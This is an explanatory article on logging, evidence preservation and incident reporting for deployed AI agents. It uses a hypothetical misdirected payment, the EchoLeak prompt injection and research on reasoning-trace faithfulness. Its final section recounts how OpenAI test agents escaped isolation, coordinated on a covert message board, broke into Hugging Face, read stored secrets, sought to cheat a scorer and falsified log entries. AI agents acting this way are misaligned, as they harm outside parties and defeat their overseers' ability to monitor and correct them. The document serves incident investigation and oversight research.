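# Event-triggered logging and incident reporting for deployed AI agents

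## What are an AI agent's activity records, and when are they kept or lost?

Event-triggered logging means continuously recording what a system does, deleting most of the record after a set time, and keeping the part around any event that meets a defined condition. Incident reporting means telling someone outside the organisation, such as a regulator, that something went wrong. Aviation and the car industry have long used both. Researchers and governments are now working out how they should apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by taking actions through tools such as a browser, a code runner or an account.

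An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model alone cannot pay a bill or open a file. The software around it, called scaffolding, assembles the model's input, finds any tool request in its output, runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), similarly defines an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools.

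An agent's activity record is the stored data from this loop. It includes the inputs, the reasoning trace, the tool calls and their results, the outputs, and metadata such as timestamps. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working out what to do. With an ordinary chatbot, one question and one answer may be enough to explain a bad result. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's failure unfolds across a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, and the cause may lie several steps before the harm.

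### A wrong payment, line by line

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The firm runs the scaffolding on its own server and rents the model from an AI developer. The agent's tools are the firm's mailbox, a supplier register on an accounting-software company's servers, and the firm's bank account. One Monday the office manager starts the agent, and within twenty seconds it sends €8,460 to a fraudster.

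| Time | Entry in the record | Who has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:01 | Standing instructions: pay only into accounts listed in the supplier register; refer anything above €10,000 to a person | Furniture maker, model developer |
| 09:00:02 | Task from the office manager: pay the invoices due this week | Furniture maker, model developer |
| 09:00:06 | Mailbox search. Result: one invoice for €8,460 in the timber supplier's name, with a note that its bank account has changed | Furniture maker, model developer, email host |
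| 09:00:11 | Register lookup for the timber supplier. Result: the request timed out | Furniture maker, accounting-software company |
| 09:00:14 | Scaffolding passes an empty result to the model in place of the time-out error | Furniture maker; the developer has only the empty result |
| 09:00:17 | Reasoning trace: no entry in the register, so probably a new supplier; amount below the limit; use the account on the invoice | Model developer; furniture maker, if the developer passes the trace on |
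| 09:00:19 | Payment order for €8,460 to the account on the invoice. Result: accepted | Furniture maker, model developer, bank |
| 09:00:22 | Final message to the office manager: this week's invoice is paid | Furniture maker, model developer |

The 09:00:14 entry points to a fault in the scaffolding, which turned a time-out into an empty result, so the error never reached the model. Retraining or replacing the model would not fix that fault. Someone who had only the instructions and the bank's entry would see that the agent paid an unlisted account against orders, and would probably blame the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the same type of failure, in which a coding agent cannot fix a bug because it does not receive all the error messages. The paper recommends separate logs for the model and for each part of the scaffolding, so that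 investigators can assess what each contributed.

Of all the entries, only the reasoning trace can indicate whether the model overlooked the rule about the register or considered it and found a reason not to follow it. But the trace is imperfect evidence because, as Ezell and colleagues note, the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its action.

Real agents have improvised in similar ways. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that the AI developer Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy would not load, the model looked for the real form, found it on the State Department's live site and submitted its answers there. It did this 20 times in May and August, each time with an unfinished visa application.

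How an event is classified can depend on the record. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), separates attacks on AI systems from harm that follows misuse or malfunction. NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that breach its operator's limits or oversight, such as unauthorised financial transactions. Their definition excludes actions that an adversary directed, for instance through prompt injection (planting instructions in material the agent will read). In the run above, the fraudster supplied a false account number but did not tell the agent to skip the register. The agent departed from its instructions after a software fault. If the fraudster's email had contained hidden text ordering the agent to skip the register, the payment would fall outside the definition. Distinguishing the two cases requires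 the email and the middle of the record. If the bank had refused the payment, the run might instead count as a near miss, an event that could easily have become an incident but did not.

### Four decisions

Discussions of "logging" an agent tend to merge four decisions: whether to have the software record an event, whether to preserve the record past its scheduled deletion, whether to report the event to anyone outside the organisation, and whom to give access to the record.

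The furniture maker could decide each of these separately. It could record every step and still let the file expire after two weeks. It could tell its bank and its insurer about the loss without handing over the reasoning trace, or give an investigator the whole trace and publish nothing. It could also report a payment whose records it has already lost. Pustozerova and colleagues explicitly distinguish the evidence an organisation must log to reconstruct an incident from the smaller amount it should disclose in a report. Monitoring an agent is also separate from keeping its records. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compare live monitoring to a filter that immediately deletes a harmful chat message, which can work without anyone keeping the chat.

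Existing law mostly covers particular kinds of record, which often exclude an agent's inner workings. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must log events automatically, and companies must keep those logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act does not specify which fields to log for tool calls or memory changes, and that its high-risk requirements now start only in December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another. Algorithmic trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), and neither is paying invoices. The same survey notes that US rules for broker-dealers protect the firm's books and do not cover an agent's internal trace. Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* that a US federal agency's use of AI does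 not by itself create a record the agency must preserve. The furniture maker will have to keep its invoices and bank statements for tax purposes, but contracts and default settings largely determine how long the rest of the record lasts.

### Who holds which part

No single party in the example has all the records. The furniture maker is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use, and it can see the most because the scaffolding runs on its server. The developer has whatever passed through the model, which includes the empty result but not the time-out that caused it. Tool providers see even less. Chan and colleagues note that each generally knows only about the requests made to its own service, so the bank has a record of the valid payment order but not of the failed lookup. The office manager, as the user, may hold details that no company stored, such as the permissions she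 gave the agent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the context that users provide. The timber supplier, the injured third party, has its own genuine invoice, which is still unpaid.

Parties that hold different parts of the record can differ greatly in how confidently they can explain an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can collect prompts, logs and tool calls, which let it trace the path through its own systems with medium confidence. The model's provider also has the training data and can link the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The regulator starts with only the reported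 outputs and whatever the firm supplies, and by the time it investigates, the provider has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the party first affected by an incident often has the most difficulty getting the evidence that would best explain it.

These parts also disappear at different speeds. In their ordering, the contents of the processor's memory go first, sometimes within a single request. The full text given to the model is usually lost when the request ends unless someone saved it. Logs last as long as their settings allow. A database such as the supplier register stays available but changes as people edit it. The model itself is stable, though only the developer can examine it. Tool providers set their own limits on how long they keep logs. GitHub, which hosts software projects, advises business customers to stream its audit logs to a separate system if they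 want them beyond the default period.

Suppose the accounting-software company deletes its server logs after 7 days, the furniture maker deletes its scaffolding log after 14 days, and the developer deletes its copy after 30 days, the default Ezell and colleagues reported for Anthropic in 2025. If the timber supplier calls on day 38 to ask for its money, only the email, the instructions and the bank's entry remain. Those records support the wrong explanation, that the model simply disobeyed.

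An agent's activity records can be lost without being deleted. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite.

It is still unsettled who is responsible for keeping an agent's records together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build the logging, that deployers configure and protect it, and that whoever coordinates several agents keeps their records coherent across organisations. In the US, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists evidence collection and the division of duties among developers, deployers and users as future work.

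### Buffers, windows and triggers

A rolling buffer is a log that deletes its oldest entries to make room for new ones. Its retention window is how long a record survives in it if nothing intervenes. For a buffer of fixed size, the window is *W = C / r*, where *C* is the capacity and *r* is the rate at which the agent fills it. If the furniture maker's scaffolding log holds 700 megabytes and the agent writes 50 megabytes a day, the window is 14 days. At the end of the quarter, when the agent handles four times as many invoices and writes 200 megabytes a day, the window shrinks to 3.5 days. A policy that sets retention in days therefore needs enough storage for the busiest period.

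A preservation trigger is a condition that stops a record from being deleted on schedule. It works only if the delay between the event and the trigger is shorter than the window *W*. A telephone call on day 38 comes too late for every log in the example except the bank's. An automatic rule that fires whenever the agent pays an account it could not find in the register would have saved the record within seconds.

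A reporting trigger is a condition that requires the organisation to tell someone outside it, and it can reasonably require stronger evidence than a preservation trigger. A preservation trigger can tolerate many false alarms, cases in which it fires and nothing of concern has happened, because the saved records take up only a few megabytes and the firm can delete them later. A report takes up a regulator's time and may expose the firm to penalties. The unlisted account might justify saving the record at once but reporting it only after someone confirms the loss.

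The furniture maker could avoid having to choose triggers by keeping everything forever. It would then have the full record on day 38, but also a permanent copy of its correspondence, its bank details and its suppliers' data. The main drawback is the risk to privacy. Removing names may not be enough to protect this data, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had pseudonymised or aggregated. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA also warns that feeding everything into one analysis platform becomes costly and brittle as the data grows. The US federal baseline for keeping security logs is finite, at six months searchable and one year retrievable.

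Keeping no records protects privacy best, but it makes most explanations of what an agent did impossible. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that without logs of prompts, tool calls and retrieved sources, it can be hard to prove what data an AI system accessed, what it did or how someone manipulated it. Some customers deliberately choose not to have records kept, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which the companies store no data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may then be impossible.

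Event-triggered preservation falls between the two. It is close to what Ezell and colleagues recommend, which is keeping complete logs for a set initial period, extending that period when an investigation needs them, and starting with a longer one where mistakes are more likely or more serious, as when an agent can make purchases. It depends on a person or an automated rule detecting the problem before the logs are deleted, so it suits a wrong payment better than a harm that emerges slowly. Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent whose bias might become apparent only across many decisions, long after a short retention period has expired for the early ones. Pustozerova and colleagues raise a similar worry about attackers who gradually corrupt an agent's memory, which may take more than six months to discover.

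Transport has three working models for matching data to events. In flight data monitoring, airlines routinely analyse data from ordinary flights to find hazards before they cause an accident. In triggered transmission, an aircraft automatically sends its flight data once its systems detect an emergency, so the data is available even if no one recovers the wreck. A car's event data recorder saves a few seconds of data around a crash.

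## What must a record contain to explain an incident?

A preservation trigger can save only what the software has already recorded. Ezell and colleagues work out what the software should record by matching each possible cause of an incident to the information that would confirm it or rule it out. They borrow this approach from accident investigation. Aviation investigators, for instance, use a classification system to trace a crash from the pilot's mistake back through poor supervision to the airline's decisions.

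### Three types of cause

System factors are problems in how companies built the agent, and they stay the same from one use to the next. They can be in the training data, the training method, the scaffolding or the system prompt (the standing instructions the agent receives in every use). In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

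Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent. For example, the task may be unclear, a tool may be unavailable, or a web page may contain false information or a prompt injection.

Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handles what it receives. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They use these terms to classify observable behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

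The furniture maker's wrong payment involved all three kinds of cause. The forged invoice and the register's time-out were contextual factors. The scaffolding turned the time-out into an empty result, which is a system factor. The model then made an error of understanding when it inferred from the empty result that the supplier was new, and it chose to pay despite the rule about unlisted accounts. Separating the causes is useful because different people can fix them. The firm can repair its scaffolding, for instance, but only the developer can retrain the model to stop when it cannot check a rule.

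Ezell and colleagues set out which information helps to identify which type of cause:

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | | |
| User's prompts, and outside information such as web pages | | Yes | |
| Logs of each scaffolding component | Yes | | |
| Reasoning traces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model's responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
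| Timestamps, identifiers and other metadata | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation, change logs and code | Yes | | |
| Tool details: version, permissions, stored data, state, errors | | Yes | |
| Settings and access to the model, mainly for reconstruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rows are useful only when read together. For example, the user's prompt counts only as evidence of contextual factors, but nobody can tell whether an agent misread a request without seeing it.

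Some system factors are hard to identify even with full access. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Logs of individual conversations could contain the flattery but not its cause. OpenAI had to review its training changes, and it concluded only that several changes that had each seemed beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

### EchoLeak

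Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a user's mailbox. In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs showed that an attacker could email someone hidden instructions. Copilot's model would follow them and disclose confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

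The public advisories describe how Copilot's scaffolding failed to filter out the malicious text and to stop the confidential data from leaving, but they do not explain why the model complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden text from a user's request, or it may have identified the text as malicious and obeyed it anyway. The right repair depends on which of these happened. If the model could not tell the two apart, Microsoft could label outside text more clearly. If it could, better labels would probably achieve little, and the model would need training to give outsiders' instructions less weight.

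The advisories also omit how the filters worked and which kinds of emails could get past them, so an outsider cannot judge whether the patch stops this type of attack or only the versions that Aim Labs tried. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the email as Copilot ingested it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, any reasoning traces, and the change logs for Microsoft's defences, including the patch.

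### The exact input

The intermediate prompts are important because the model works from the context, the input that the scaffolding assembles for each call, and not from the conversation on the user's screen. The context contains the system prompt, earlier messages, tool results and anything the agent has retrieved from its memory. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the scaffolding may cut or summarise the older parts.

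The office manager at the furniture maker saw only her own instruction and the confirmation that the agent had paid. Suppose she had given it 300 invoices, and the scaffolding had dropped the oldest text to make room, including the rule about the register. The saved conversation would still begin with the rule, so an investigator would think the model had ignored it. Only the exact input the model received when it decided to pay would show that the rule was missing. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing the full context because manipulated text may be present only briefly and leave no trace after the run.

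Commercial logs may not include the text of a model's prompts and responses. Microsoft Azure's *Audit Agent Actions* describes the log of an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems. For each tool call, the log holds the arguments and the result. For each model call, the listed fields include the model's name and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the prompt and the response, but not the text. In one example, the prompt is 29,828 tokens long, or around 20,000 words. An investigator would have to reconstruct that prompt from other entries and could not be sure of the result.

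The model's name may not identify the exact version, since GPT-4o kept its name through the April 2025 update. Ezell and colleagues ask for the exact versions of the model and the system around it, along with settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

### What replay can show

With the exact input and the same version of the model, an investigator can run the step again, which is called replay. Because of the randomness, the model may respond differently each time, so a single replay proves very little. If a model makes a mistake with probability *p*, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent runs is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. A mistake that happens 5% of the time has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

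Replay is more informative when the investigator changes one thing and compares the results. The furniture maker could run the decision 50 times with the empty result and 50 times with the original time-out error. If the agent paid the fraudster in 40 of the first 50 runs and 2 of the second 50, that would be strong evidence that the scaffolding fault mattered.

The same method can test individual steps in a reasoning trace. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small open models solve mathematics problems and then restarted them 50 times from each step. Let *V(s)* be the probability that the model reaches its original answer from the trace so far, *s*, and *Q(s, a)* the probability once the next step, *a*, is added. The importance of the step is the difference:

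*A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)*

The researchers counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The two passages looked equally important, but one made no difference, while the other, in which the model found a wrong sign, raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

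There may be no single line in a record where the run went wrong. When the model that used extended reasoning got an answer wrong, it shifted gradually towards that answer in 59% of cases. A single step accounted for at least half of the shift in only 24%.

Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a mathematics problem. Fifty restarts at each of 300 steps would mean 15,000 runs, and the firm cannot send the money again each time, so it would need a simulated bank and a copy of the register as it stood that morning. The simulation could itself affect the result. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that models can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. The developer must also still have the old model and be willing to give access to it. Even then, replay shows how often a model acts in a certain way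 on a given input, but cannot prove what drove the run that caused the harm.

### Memory and autonomy

The cause may also lie outside the run that an investigator replays. Pustozerova and colleagues, who collected the views of 23 experts, argue that a report on an attack should describe a trajectory, the whole sequence of events that led to the incident. One reason is that an agent's memory can carry the effects of an attack into a later run. Suppose a fraudster's email in March leads the furniture maker's agent to save a note that the timber supplier has a new bank account, and the agent pays that account in June. The June run might look normal. To find the cause, the firm would need to know when the agent wrote the note and which email it came from.

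The paper therefore recommends logging each time an agent reads from or writes to its memory. If the agent can change the memory, the firm should save the memory's full contents. If the agent can only read it, a version number is enough, provided there is one. The firm should also record where outside data came from, though how far back that record must go is unresolved. The experts also do not know how much activity before and after an incident a firm has to log to identify the incident.

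Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish the autonomy that a design allows from the autonomy an agent actually had at the time. A firm's policy might require a person to approve every payment, while a setting on the day let the agent pay by itself. An investigator who relied on the policy would wrongly conclude that a person had approved the payment. Azure's log partly covers this by recording whether the agent handled an incident autonomously or under review, and whether a person approved or rejected a proposed action. A recorded approval does not show that the person read the proposal first.

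The record needs to show which tools the agent used. An agent may have access to twenty tools and use two, so a list of available tools does not explain what it did. When several agents work together, the record also needs their messages to each other, because each agent may perform as expected and still contribute to a failure. If the computers' clocks are not synchronized, the order of events can be uncertain.

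These recommendations, like those of Ezell and colleagues, come from expert judgement and analysis of known cases. Neither paper tests whether having all the recommended fields helps investigators explain more incidents correctly.

### Tying an action to an agent

The bank needs to know who made a payment. If the furniture maker's agent logged in with the office manager's password, the bank's records would show that she made the payment herself. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording which identity the agent used for each tool call and who delegated the task to it.

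That helps the furniture maker but not the bank, which cannot see the firm's logs. Chan and colleagues propose attaching an agent identifier to important outputs such as payments. The bank would learn from a basic identifier that an agent was involved, and from a more specific one which agent it was. The identifier could be a short header in requests to the bank's software, like the headers web browsers send. It could point to an "agent card" that lists the agent's developer, deployer, user, tools and permissions. A regulator that received complaints about a scam could use the identifiers on the transactions to find the deployer and ask it to investigate or shut down the agent.

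An ordinary header is easy to fake or leave out, so Chan and colleagues suggest that unique identifiers may need cryptographic proof of where they came from. The scheme relies mainly on deployers to attach the identifiers. Someone who runs a downloaded model privately can leave the identifier off, although a tool provider could refuse requests without one. Because an agent card may identify the user, Chan and colleagues would require more information only where the risk is higher.

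### Shared formats

Matching the firm's records with the developer's or the bank's is easier if all the records use the same format. The leading candidate is OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does. It gives each request a trace ID and records each operation within the request, such as a tool call, as a "span" with its own ID and a link to the operation that started it. Azure's log includes these IDs, so an investigator can follow a request from the user's message to the agent's response.

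OpenTelemetry also has conventions for naming the data that generative AI produces. Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, a developer's guide to monitoring agents, reported in October that these conventions were still experimental and less mature for cooperating agents than for single model calls. Different toolkits may use different names for the same field. If an update renames a field, a dashboard that filters on the old name can silently miss data, and an automatic preservation trigger that depends on that name could fail in the same way.

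To adopt the conventions, engineers must map each agent framework's operations to them, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing it.

Even a standard log may lack the most useful evidence. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, advises developers to keep prompts out of traces by default. This is sensible for a dashboard that many employees can open, but the firm would then need to store the exact input elsewhere, with tighter access or sensitive passages redacted.

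Formal standards are no further along. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging. Pustozerova and colleagues discuss two other ISO/IEC documents, on controlling AI systems and on human oversight. They found in September 2026 that no standard existed for reporting security incidents involving agents.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

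The reasoning trace is the easiest part of the record to read and is sometimes decisive. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. Taylor and colleagues consider reasoning traces the most informative signal now available for monitoring AI systems. But researchers have repeatedly found that traces omit things that influenced the model.

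A common test is to plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, researchers check whether the trace mentions it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). A model can also write a false explanation. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which Anthropic examined the internal computations of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the computations revealed what readers could not tell from the text, that the model had invented plausible reasoning for an answer it had been given.

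The most relevant evidence for agents concerns information that arrives through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle refugees. They added an identically worded cue about the user's views to either the user's message or a tool result. Among the answers that matched those views, they counted how many of the traces recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

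In all 15 models, the traces recorded that decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most 7 points. Traces also recorded the decision less often when the models had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as an email chain, than when they received a summary.

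The experiment used opinions instead of attacks, and the researchers wrote the tool call themselves, so the percentages may not apply to a case like EchoLeak. They are still concerning because agents get much of their information from emails, files and web pages. A trace that does not mention a suspicious email is weak evidence that the email had no effect. A trace in which the model plans to break a rule and then does so is much stronger evidence about the cause. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents generally did what they had decided to do but often drew the wrong conclusions from their own reasoning, which supports relying more on the stated decision than on the argument for it.

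How much a trace explains may also depend on the task's difficulty. Du and colleagues found that the hardest mathematics problems almost always produced at least one consequential step, while easier ones did so less often. If this also holds for agents, the trace of a routine payment may reveal less about its cause than the trace of a complicated investigation.

Reading the trace more carefully, or having another AI model read it, solves only part of the problem. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. Models trained for the task came close to that limit when the final answer was wrong, but not when it was right. That is encouraging for incident investigation, which mostly deals with failures. However, training them required many thousands of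 replays, and the results are for mathematics.

A trace is therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses to test against other evidence. In the furniture maker's case, the trace suggests that the model took the empty result to mean that the supplier was new. Investigators can use the scaffolding log to confirm that the result was empty, then replay the decision with the error message restored to see whether it changes. They can also use independent logs to check an agent's own account of its work, which has been false in some real incidents.

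Traces may become less useful as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over their traces, which makes a trace harder to fake. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some common training methods can increase that control, and that other improvements let models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their traces. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar trend in pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

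Today's agents store memories as text, but *Loss of Oversight* warns that future systems may store them as lists of numbers that people cannot read. A firm could then preserve an agent's entire memory and still be unable to tell what was in it.

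## What have real incidents shown about agents' records?

The best documented failures of AI agents come from training and testing inside AI companies. Developers keep fuller records of those runs than most customers keep of theirs, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of several that went wrong. Readers can work out from these accounts how long the evidence sat in the records before anyone acted on it, and how much people could explain with it once they looked.

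### Warning signs at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many of the agents that received them looked for ways to cheat.

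The agents' behaviour had left traces for months. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an agent first wrote its own file in April to an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note there asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found the note and began using the server as a message board. By 26 May some agents were reaching the internet through the server, and around that date an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

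A month later, on 27 June, an automatic alert about unusual scanning inside the research network led staff to the same activity. The staff who responded traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and correctly identified the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it failed. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI reports that even then, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board and its significance. The logs had recorded the activity and the alert had flagged it by 27 June, but the finding had apparently not reached the people who could act on it.

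OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents had a new message board running by the next day, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### What the July clean-up removed

After the outage, OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and started a rebuilt version on 6 July. It is less clear what happened to the old messages. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) summarises a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference and lists deleting the messages among the company's steps. OpenAI gave a similar account to three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning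 and collaboration* that the company attested the rebuild had erased every message on the old board.

Both accounts can be true if the messages disappeared from the working server but survived in the preserved storage. OpenAI's report quotes the note of 12 May and gives its time to the minute, so some evidence of the messages survived. But almost everything the outside investigators examined dated from 7 July or later. At their request, OpenAI also shared a transcript from 26 June, in which an agent discovers other agents leaving messages. That transcript outlasted the messages on the server, which is a good reason to keep records in more than one place.

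Responders to a break-in have to remove the intruder quickly, and wiping a machine is often the safest way to do that, but wiping can also destroy the best evidence of what the intruder did. OpenAI's next clean-up shows the value of copying the evidence first.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its systems. The company did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

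On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity. Its agents were intruding into OpenAI's own systems, and had continued to do so after losing access to Hugging Face's systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

Agents had been keeping files in an outside account, and the responders preserved those files before removing them. On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. Its own investigation had turned up the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI learned that its agents were probably responsible only when the two companies compared evidence,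 nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. It announced this on 21 July.

OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

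### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through security data, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The company had locked the agents out by 13 July, two days after they first got in.

Hugging Face's later technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Almost 7,700 of them took place on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Some of this information came from outside Hugging Face's own logs, according to the summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had worked from a computing environment that belonged to a customer of another company. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the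 agents' logs from that environment and matched them with its own. Without those logs, it would have had a record of what reached its systems but would have known much less about the preparations.

The volume of data was a problem, so Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the logs. It estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own servers, and it advises others to have one ready before an incident.

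Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail from this evidence, but its explanation of the motive was an inference. By the time it published the timeline, OpenAI had admitted responsibility, and Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to steal the solutions to their test.

### What the transcripts and messages added

Wijk and colleagues had the evidence that Hugging Face lacked. They spent six days at OpenAI, under terms that let the company redact non-public information, and examined about 1,300 transcripts with complete reasoning traces. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the new message board, which about 1,200 agents had used. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

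The reasoning traces and messages pointed to a different motive. Many agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They hoped Hugging Face's data would help them understand that scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using such a check. The investigators could not have learned of this false belief from a log of the agents' actions alone.

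The messages also helped identify what had triggered the agents' behavior. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the impossible tasks were a contextual factor. To find a system factor, OpenAI had to go back to training transcripts, which showed that one of the models had increasingly probed its surroundings for unintended shortcuts as training went on and had sometimes been rewarded for it.

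Even this exceptionally rich record had gaps:

- **Times.** The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate them.
- **Missing activity.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's run, often because its computing environment had reset. To measure the loss, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
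- **Events outside the model.** Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including several that were coordinating the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, but they could not establish what it was.

The investigators found falsified tool-call entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The cases they found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different copies of the record, but neither report establishes whether they do.

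The investigators' findings also depended on how OpenAI chose the transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. This sample mostly showed agents that took part in the break-in and underrepresented those that used the main message board for other things. After the investigators pointed out the sample's limitations, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym run that had touched the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report as a result.

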